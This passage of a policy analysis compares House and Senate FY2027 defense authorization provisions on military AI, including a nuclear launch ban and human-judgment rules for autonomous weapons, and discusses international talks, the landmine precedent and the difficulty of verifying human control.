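Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee, released their first proposals on 26 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The committee approved its bill late on Thursday 4 June, after "politically charged" debates about the Iran war and other subjects, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) described them. (Liang dates the approval to 5 June.)

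Most of the AI proposals came too late for that debate. Gillibrand introduced her bill only two days before the vote. Trump signed his order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 on 5 June, and the Schiff and Coons-Reed bills followed on 8 June. The Senate committee completed its draft on 10 June, so it could draw on all of them.

The two drafts differ most in who writes the rules. The House committee would instruct the Pentagon to update its own directive to address a list of subjects, while the Senate committee would write the rules into law. If the Pentagon wanted an attack drone that nobody could call off after launch, the House draft would let officials permit it in the revised directive, as long as they also set some requirement for human involvement. The Senate draft would make the drone illegal unless an exemption covered it, because the draft requires weapons to include a way for people to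 intervene or end the attack.

The table compares the drafts on five points. A dash means that neither Liang's account nor the House committee's section headings mention a provision.

| Element | House committee draft | Senate committee draft | What applies if the final act omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch ban | – | Bars AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | The policy statement of 2024 (Section 1638) |
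| Human judgment standard | The Pentagon writes its own requirements for "human involvement" | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" | Directive 3000.09 |
| Review before fielding | Left to the updated directive | Puts the directive's review process into law and adds test criteria | Directive 3000.09, with some reports to Congress |
| Incident repository | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Pentagon policy |
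| Surveillance limits | – | Included, but less specific than in other Democratic senators' bills | The Constitution and existing surveillance law |

The incident programmes may overlap less than their names suggest. The House Armed Services Committee put its version under "Cybersecurity", so it may be meant mainly for hacked or flawed software, while the Senate's repository would clearly cover a drone that picked the wrong target. The House committee also placed its section on autonomous systems right after one on a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models.

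### What the Senate committee took and what it left

Liang reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted the AI rules into the base text, the draft from which a committee starts work. Removing them would then have required a majority vote. Reed and Coons's seniority probably helped. Reed is the top Democrat on the committee, and Coons is the top Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defense spending bill. Gillibrand and Slotkin also sit on the Armed Services Committee, but the committee did not base its text on their bills.

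The committee added large parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill, including "ultimate human responsibility". It left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets and the more detailed protections against domestic surveillance in the other senators' bills. Liang describes no provision like Gillibrand's requirement that both chambers vote before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon.

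A separate section comes from a bill by Kelly and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican. It would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". This is relevant to automation bias, because officers who have stopped planning strikes without software will find it harder to notice when the software is wrong. But the section would require only an assessment, and the rest of the draft mostly supports wider use of generative AI and autonomous software agents.

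Other parts of the draft would affect military AI less directly. PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an automated summary on the PolicyRisk site, lists a rule that contractors using AI must submit a machine-readable inventory of the AI's components before winning a contract and update it within 48 hours of a change. This inventory could help investigators work out which software a weapon was running. The draft would also add $27 million for the Pentagon's inspector general.

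The committee imposed tougher limits on other subjects. According to PRIA, the draft would bar the Pentagon from spending 2027 money to reduce US forces in Europe below 76,000 for more than 45 days. Liang mentions no such spending limit for the AI rules. Attaching one to the nuclear launch ban would have exposed officials who broke the ban to penalties under the Antideficiency Act.

A supporter of arms control could also welcome the launch ban but dislike much of the rest of the bill. The same summary describes authority for up to two new nuclear weapon programmes, one surface-launched and one air-launched. A president who planned to cut nuclear forces below their 2025 level would generally have to send Congress an assessment from Strategic Command at least 60 days beforehand.

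### How earlier instructions to the Pentagon have fared

Congress recently used the House committee's approach in the 2026 authorization act, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, several of which directed the Pentagon to write its own policies. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) reviewed the provisions' progress for the Institute for Law & AI in *The NDAA*.

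One provision ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. By 30 June there was no public sign that the committee existed, though the law did not require the Pentagon to announce it. The committee's report to Congress, due on 31 January 2027, must include guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making", but Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own.

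Another provision requires a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The method is due in June 2027 and the first assessments in January 2028, two years after the act became law. The assessments must cover "major" systems, which the act defines as those with at least 500 users a year. A targeting program used by 60 analysts could fall below that threshold even if it helped choose thousands of targets. Basumallik and colleagues similarly argue that some of the most powerful systems might have few users. They also criticise undefined terms such as "governance structures", which make it hard for Congress to tell whether the Pentagon has complied.

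These are early results, and a slow start does not mean the policies will be bad. Basumallik and colleagues also accept that detailed technical standards in a statute could soon be out of date. They suggest that Congress rely more on mandatory briefings, such as those the act requires within 30 days of each milestone in the work on AI models.

The authorization act can contain firm prohibitions too. The 2019 act effectively banned the government from using certain equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and the 2026 act banned some foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's. Those bans are easier to apply than a standard of human judgment, because a purchasing officer can look up who made a product. The nuclear launch ban resembles them more than the other AI rules do, because it forbids one use outright instead of leaving the Pentagon to write a policy.

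The House approach also depends on who updates the directive. In a 9 January memo that Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Officials who follow that instruction would have reason to choose the weakest form of human involvement that Congress would accept.

### From the committees to the December text

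The House passed its bill in July. The House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), dated 23 July, presented the bill mainly as a way to rebuild the arms industry and improve readiness. Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs had introduced their bill on human control of autonomous weapons only six days earlier.

In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's bill, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed a version. If it never did, the committee's AI rules went into the final negotiations without the backing of a full Senate vote, and negotiators can trade such provisions away more easily.

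Congress can settle these differences without a formal conference committee. The leaders of the two armed services committees did so for the previous year's act, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). They released their agreement on 8 December 2025. The House approved it two days later by 312 votes to 112, the Senate accepted it unchanged on 17 December by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it the next day.

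Most members have little influence over individual provisions under this procedure. If the negotiators drop a rule that only one chamber wanted, a member who supports it must usually either accept the whole act without it or vote against military pay, shipbuilding and everything else. Reed, who helped write the AI rules, probably took part in the talks, because his post would normally give him a part in them.

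The senators' draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and Hegseth wants Congress to authorise his Autonomous Warfare Command. The senators could have made their support for a new command conditional on the AI rules, although the Pentagon's November memo claimed that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not legislate.

The House committee released the 4,110-page text on 8 December 2026. Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* describes it as containing a House-Senate agreement, at least on Space Force funding, but reports that the two chambers appeared to be "on different paths" over how to pass it. The Senate wanted to combine the act with other legislation, including a stopgap to keep the government open after funding ran out on 11 December. House appropriators had released a separate stopgap. The House Rules Committee, which sets the terms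 for debate, planned to take up the defense text on 9 December.

As of that evening, Congress had not passed the act and Trump had not signed it. If the Senate changes the package after the House votes, the House will have to vote again. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year since 1961, so failing to pass this one would be unusual.

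The opening titles of the December text, on procurement and research, contain several sections about autonomy. The U.S. House of Representatives lists one on standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, one on "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed ships, and one on a plan for army-style reconnaissance units built around drones. Judging by their headings, these sections are mostly about making such systems work and putting them into service. None of them is the proposed launch ban, human judgment standard, review process, incident repository or surveillance limits.

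The negotiators may still have kept the Senate's rules. The rules could be in a later title, on cyberspace, where the House committee had put its own section on autonomous weapons policy, or elsewhere. The final text could keep, weaken or omit each of the five elements.

### What the advocates had asked for

Liang warned in the summer that the Senate's AI rules faced "an uncertain path" to final passage. He was describing the June drafts, and even the stronger of those fell well short of what the ACA wanted. If the December text kept every provision Liang describes, Kimball would get the launch ban but not the ban on AI in nuclear targeting or the physical separation of warning software from launch authority. The general rules on testing and incidents might produce some of the information Kimball wants about AI in nuclear operations, but only about the systems they cover.

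The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, called for "robust guardrails" in the 2027 act so that the Pentagon would uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops AI. The Senate draft would meet much of this request by requiring covered systems to comply with the law of armed conflict and applicable treaties, and by adding tests and human supervision. The House draft would do so only if the Pentagon wrote adequate guardrails itself. The House had already passed its bill by October, so the think tank's best hope was that negotiators would choose the Senate's language.

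### How the act would affect the new directive

Whatever happens to the 2027 act, three earlier ones already require the Pentagon to tell Congress about Directive 3000.09. Basumallik and colleagues describe them:

- Under the 2024 act, the Pentagon must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why it did so.
- Under the 2025 act, it must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed under the directive.
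- Under the 2026 act, it must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

The waiver notices should tell Congress how often officials waive the senior review, although an unclassified notice is not necessarily a public one.

All three duties take effect after the Pentagon has acted. If a deputy secretary signed a new directive on 10 December, the briefing would not be due until 9 January, six days after the Congress that debated the AI bills had ended. The duty to report waivers also depends on what the directive requires. If the new version drops senior review for a class of weapon, officials will not need a waiver to field it, so the committees will not get a notice.

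If the Senate committee's rules become law, they will override anything looser in the directive. The Pentagon could add requirements but could not remove the ones in the statute. A statute that lists the steps of the review would fix them in law. One that only required the Pentagon to follow "Directive 3000.09", without specifying a version, might let officials loosen the legal duty by rewriting the directive. Slotkin's bill does specify a version. The Senate draft has a small weakness because it requires systems to comply with "Department of Defense policy" as well as with the law, so that part of the duty would change whenever the policy did.

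If the House committee's approach prevails, the Pentagon could satisfy both Congress and Trump's memorandum with a single document. The delay in the new directive, which was due on 3 September, may then be useful. If the act passes before the directive is finished, the directive will have to cover the subjects on Congress's list. Otherwise officials will have to revise it again, which should not be hard because the memorandum already orders a yearly review. Either way, the Pentagon would decide how much human involvement to require.

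If the final act contains neither version, the directive will remain the only general rule on human judgment in autonomous weapons. A deputy secretary could then weaken or remove it without asking Congress, but would have to brief the defense committees within 30 days.

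## The limits of a US law when rivals are not bound

An act of Congress binds only the United States. China and Russia could keep building weapons that choose their own targets, so opponents of the 2026 bills can argue that a US law would put the United States at a disadvantage. This argument is much stronger against some limits than others.

### The case against restraining one side

China and Russia are both working on military AI. The Irregular Warfare Center describes an ungoverned race between them and the United States, and cites research on China's use of AI in managing warships. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Jamming in the war in Ukraine is so heavy that drones often lose contact with their pilots before they reach a target.

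According to Getto, the US military regarded human-in-the-loop rules as an unacceptable delay. The bills already accept much of this objection for defence, since all of them make some allowance for systems that shoot down incoming missiles. The objection is stronger for attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jamming cuts the link to 70% of a commander's drones before they find anything to hit. If the law makes those drones stop searching, the commander needs more than three times as many to carry out the same number of attacks, while an enemy without such a law needs no extra drones. Approving each target also takes time and trained people.

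Congress could lift a ban once a war began, but engineers need years to design and test a weapon. Gillibrand's ban covers development as well as use, so US forces might have none of the banned weapons ready when Congress lifted it. A rival could also read the statute in peacetime and prepare for it, for example by buying more jammers.

### Limits worth having alone

None of this applies to the nuclear launch ban. If Russia let software launch its missiles, the United States would gain nothing by doing the same, because an American computer could still mistake sunlight for an attack. AI Frontiers argues that autocrats are the least likely leaders to hand such decisions to machines. China's "chairman responsibility system" gives Xi Jinping final authority over the armed forces, and a machine that could launch without him would reduce that authority.

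Russia is the hardest case for this reply. Former US officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argued that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but that Russia does. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a reason to arrange for retaliation without them. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose. By most published accounts, it could pass launch authority to a crew in a deep bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with Moscow failed, so a launch still depended on people. The United States has less need for such a system as long as its submarines can survive an attack and retaliate.

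Self-interest supports some limits on conventional weapons too. A drone that attacks its own side is no advantage, so realistic tests and firm limits on how long and where it can operate would make sense even if no rival adopted them. But self-interest is a poor argument for banning attack drones that work well, because the military would be giving up something useful. Supporters of a ban have to argue that the moral or political drawbacks of such weapons outweigh their military value, or that US restraint would lead others to hold back.

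### What a law adds to a promise

American diplomats already promise that humans will control nuclear weapons. A law would make that promise more believable abroad, because a law is harder to drop than a diplomatic pledge and other governments would see Congress debate it. The unclassified waiver notices Slotkin proposes would inform Beijing as well as American voters.

A US law could make an American negotiator's promises more credible, but only to a limited extent. A foreign government that doubts whether the Pentagon obeys its own rules will also doubt whether it obeys a statute, especially since US courts would rarely hear a case. China cannot offer the same assurance in return because the Communist Party controls its legislature, so the US law would give the negotiator no better reason to trust China's promises.

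### The landmine precedent

Supporters of acting first can point to landmines. In October 1992 Congress used the annual defense authorization act to stop exports of anti-personnel mines for one year and to make it US policy to seek international agreements on such mines. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans, both Democrats, led the effort. The next year the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend the moratorium.

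In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called on all states to stop exporting the most dangerous anti-personnel mines, and over the next few years many other governments announced their own export limits. Russia and China each suspended exports of some types.

Governments then tried to restrict the mines themselves through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which states regulate or ban particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In May 1996 they agreed to tighter rules but not to a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to write a ban outside the UN talks and sign it within 14 months. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban in Ottawa.

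The United States did not join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because other governments refused the exceptions it wanted, including one for mines in Korea. Russia, China and India also stayed out. Russia has since used mines extensively in Ukraine, and President Biden sent American anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November 2024. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the treaty because they no longer thought it safe to accept a limit that Russia, their most dangerous neighbour, did not share. Critics of the AI bills likewise object that the bills would bind the United States but not its rivals.

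The moratorium is good evidence that a national law can start a wider movement, but not that the movement will reach the rivals that matter most. An international campaign, aid workers and doctors who treated the wounded had also been pressing for a ban, and they might have succeeded without Congress.

The moratorium also required little sacrifice. In the previous ten years, the State Department had approved only ten commercial export licences for anti-personnel mines, worth less than $1 million in total. US forces could still use the mines they had. A ban on autonomous attack drones would take a weapon away from US forces, so Congress would find it harder to pass and maintain. A ban on *exporting* such drones would be a closer parallel. Manufacturers would lose some sales, but US forces would be unaffected, and other exporters could follow without disarming.

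### What the ACA wants from other governments

Kimball wants international agreements as well as a national law, and complains that the major military powers have generally resisted binding limits. Only an international agreement could restrain other countries, but a treaty would take years of talks and then need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Congress could pass a law by simple majorities, though in the Senate it would first have to get past a filibuster.

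Kimball's main international proposal is that the nuclear-armed states commit to keeping human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In his September editorial, he says the commitment should "ideally" be binding, but he would accept coordinated action. Technical talks would deal with firebreaks, and government experts would receive states' reports on nuclear AI and consider further limits.

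Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which require leaders to be ready to launch before incoming missiles land. This change may matter more than any rule about software. If a president could safely wait until the first warheads had exploded, a false alarm like Petrov's would become clear within about half an hour, and nobody would need to act on an AI-written assessment in the meantime. Waiting is safe only if a country's forces can survive a first strike. Land-based missiles in known silos are vulnerable, and submarines, the best alternative, would become more vulnerable if AI could track them.

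Kimball would add an agreement that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, and a freeze on the launchers of the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers. By his count, the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 strategic launchers, China has about 550, including unfilled silos, and France and Britain together have about 96. He thinks a freeze would not weaken any one country's deterrent. China might disagree, because a freeze would lock it into having fewer launchers than the United States or Russia.

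For conventional weapons, he wants binding international rules that require human oversight of autonomous systems and strict compliance with international law. As in the Beyer bill, "oversight" might not require much.

### What nuclear-armed states have promised

The wording of existing promises varies more than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. The table compares statements collected in the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

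| State | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 report for the NPT review: a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions | Information for the president as well as the order |
| France and Britain | 2022 paper with the United States: human control of actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | The same; France cited the paper again in 2026 |
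| Russia | 2026 report for the NPT review: human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Broad, but with no particular step named |
| China | 2024 statement with the United States: human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
| India | February 2026: decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | The decision only |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons | The decision only |

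Presidents Biden and Xi made the 2024 statement at their meeting in Peru that November. It was an important step for China, which had not publicly agreed with Washington on this before. But it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so it has the same gap as a narrow launch ban. American officials have promised more, at least on paper.

In a comment to the UN in December 2024, Russia supported human control over weapons that use AI but opposed putting terms that campaigners want, such as "meaningful human control," into international agreements, because international law does not define them. The objection has some merit, as the argument in Congress over the word "appropriate" shows, but it also suits Russia, which wants no new rules.

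According to War on the Rocks, the nuclear-armed states have made "modest progress" towards agreeing on the principle of human control. The fact sheet reports no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put it into practice.

In December 2025, UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 called for published policies on human control. The United States and Russia both voted against it. Five months later, each told the NPT review conference that humans were in control of its nuclear weapons. Both evidently prefer to make that promise in their own words rather than on terms set by the General Assembly.

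The United States had its own alternative, the voluntary 2023 political declaration on military AI, which no longer mentions nuclear weapons. The Trump administration has not rescinded the declaration, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, but Kimball says efforts to promote it have stalled. He says a separate series of summits on military AI, in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña, has done important work. The Seoul document, which the United States endorsed in 2024, did include the "informing and executing" language. Kimball says the process now lacks enough support from the United States, Russia and China.

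### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have held the main UN talks on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the CCW, the same treaty under which they failed to agree on a landmine ban. A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was the obvious occasion to begin negotiating a treaty.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the meeting. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the meeting ended on Saturday 21 November, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would bind anyone. Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the conference gave the convention's 128 member states no specific mandate to negotiate a binding text. JURIST's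 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both US and Russian opposition.

The mandate to "elaborate" still has some value, because diplomats could use it to draft a complete protocol and adopt it as binding later. But any state that dislikes the result can block it at the end, and Løvold expects more delaying tactics. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years.

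Campaigners could do what Axworthy did with the landmine treaty and take the talks elsewhere. They would have plenty of support, since 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee in November 2025, and only five, including the United States and Russia, voted against. A treaty among willing states could set a standard and put pressure on manufacturers. But it would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons widely, and withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest that some members would leave if a war came close enough.

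A member of Congress who opposes a US law because rivals are not bound should want the administration to negotiate limits in Geneva that would bind them. An administration that rejects both the law and the negotiations is objecting to limits in general, and its rivals' behaviour is only part of the reason. On 19 November, while the conference was meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

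### Trump and Xi

The US and Chinese presidents have made more progress than their diplomats made in Geneva, though they have put little of it into precise terms. Before their May meeting in Beijing, the think tank CNAS (2026) urged Trump to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons and move discussion of AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could handle the details. At the meeting, the two sides agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026).

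Kimball hoped that the September summit between Trump and Xi in Washington would start high-level talks on nuclear risks and AI. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit produced a channel for handling AI incidents and a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, but no major breakthrough. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it ended without a formal AI agreement. Xi said at the summit that AI must always stay under human control. Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

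The two militaries' working group on crisis communication then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to a Chinese defence ministry statement in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the new AI dialogue to exchange methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

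Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

If Bessent described it correctly, the agreement goes beyond the 2024 statement by covering conventional war, but it may restrict very little. He said it means that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A general ordering an invasion would satisfy that rule for every autonomous drone used in it. The agreement would therefore allow a loitering munition that finds its own target, which Gillibrand's bill would prohibit unless Congress approved it. Two governments can agree on such broad language because neither has to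 give anything up. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could define "involved" and "major" or ask their officials to try.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit the other country's bases up to 18 times a year. They could choose a missile, look at its front section and count the warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. Between visits, satellites could count silos and submarines. A missile is large, takes months to build and changes little in the day after an inspection.

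Software has none of these properties. An inspector who examined a drone on Monday would not know what software its owner loaded on Tuesday. A cryptographic hash could confirm that the drone ran the version its owner had declared, but the inspector would have to study the code to learn what that version did. That knowledge would make a rival much better at deceiving the drone in a war. Human control is even harder to observe. Two command posts may have the same screens and software and differ only in whether the officers question what they read. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states may have no means of verifying human control of each other's nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* makes the difficulty of verification one of its five guiding principles.

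Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, calls this a "double-distinguishability problem". Military and civilian networks may run the same AI software, and an observer can hardly tell which military drones or satellites use it. He adds that the openness needed to prove compliance may create security risks and fears of spying. His analysis appears in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

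States have been deceived in similar conditions. In 1969 President Nixon unilaterally gave up US biological weapons, and a 1972 treaty banned them but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which other governments fully understood only after scientists defected. Nixon's decision still looks sound, because the United States had little use for the weapons and kept its nuclear deterrent. But the case shows that even when a unilateral step leads to a treaty, other states may not comply with it.

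War provides some evidence of whether a rival uses autonomous weapons. If a drone keeps searching and attacks a moving target after jamming has cut its link, it probably selected the target without an operator. Ukrainian specialists have also taken apart captured Russian drones to see which chips and cameras they carry. Such evidence can show that a rival's weapon exceeds a limit on autonomy, but only after the rival has used it, and it provides no information about nuclear command.

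### Remedies that do not depend on reading code

The American and Chinese researchers respond mainly by proposing measures that each side can observe or carry out without opening its systems to the other. Kahl suggests shared definitions of dangerous incidents, exchanges of testing principles ("not code"), advance notice of exercises with drone swarms, and standard procedures for when an AI-enabled system does something its owner did not intend. He also suggests a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command. The table compares several of these ideas with Kimball's.

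| Proposal | What a rival could check |
|---|---|
| Commitment to human control of nuclear use (Kimball) | Almost nothing directly |
| Regular reports to an expert group (Kimball) | Whether a state files them, and whether they contradict other evidence |
| Freeze on launchers (Kimball) | Silos, submarines and bombers, largely by satellite |
| Less reliance on prompt retaliation (Kimball) | Some signs, such as exercises and the readiness of forces |
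| Notice of exercises with drone swarms (Kahl) | Whether the exercise matches the notice |
| Human approval before firing in peacetime encounters (Kahl) | Whether anyone fired, but not who or what decided |
| No AI interference with nuclear command (Kahl) | A breach, if the victim detects it and can trace it |

The peacetime pledge is one of the more promising proposals. When an American ship and a Chinese ship shadow each other at sea, neither navy gains much from letting a machine open fire, and both would fear an accident. The two countries could adopt the pledge without settling what either may do in a war, so the argument about the speed of combat hardly applies.

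Governments can easily agree to exchange reports and then neglect to send them. Members of the biological weapons treaty agreed in 1986 to exchange information on relevant laboratories every year, but in many years fewer than half have sent any. A report on nuclear AI would at least give other governments specific statements to question. Its value would depend on whether the expert group could ask follow-up questions, which Kimball's proposal that states "engage with" the group seems to allow.

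Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher who contributed to the same publication, argues that human control must be demonstrable, not merely asserted, because in many systems the person's role has shrunk to formal approval. He suggests logging cases where a system's decisions diverge sharply from what its operators expected. Kimball sees shared nuclear and conventional networks as a danger, but Sun thinks technically separating the two kinds of forces is often impractical and perhaps counterproductive, since many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both. He would rather build crisis channels that help each side tell a malfunction from an attack. The two approaches are compatible, since a state could keep warning software away from launch authority even if its bombers carried both kinds of weapon.

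Besides its call for operational safeguards, Arms Control Today has published a broader proposal. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Association, 2026), by the organisers of a new initiative, calls for governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices constrain them. Acting early makes sense for nuclear command, where engineers are still deciding which systems to connect. It is too late to do so for attack drones and targeting software, which armies already use. Companies could help design tests, but the treatment of Anthropic suggests that a firm which insists on limits may be excluded from the discussion.

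Progress will probably begin with small steps. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has lasted through several bad periods in relations because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust", according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). A US law can sensibly be tested the same way, by whether it serves US interests without relying on trust. The nuclear launch ban passes this test without any agreement, since the United States would want the ban even if China and Russia cheated. For attack drones, Congress could copy the condition in its 1985 ban on anti-satellite tests and let the limit lapse if a rival fielded the restricted weapons first. But a rival's software update would be much harder to detect than a test in space. If the president alone decided when a rival had fielded the weapons, the condition would work much like a waiver. A limit that expired unless Congress renewed it every few years would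 be safer, because members would have to review the evidence about China and Russia each time, including whatever engineers had found in captured drones.
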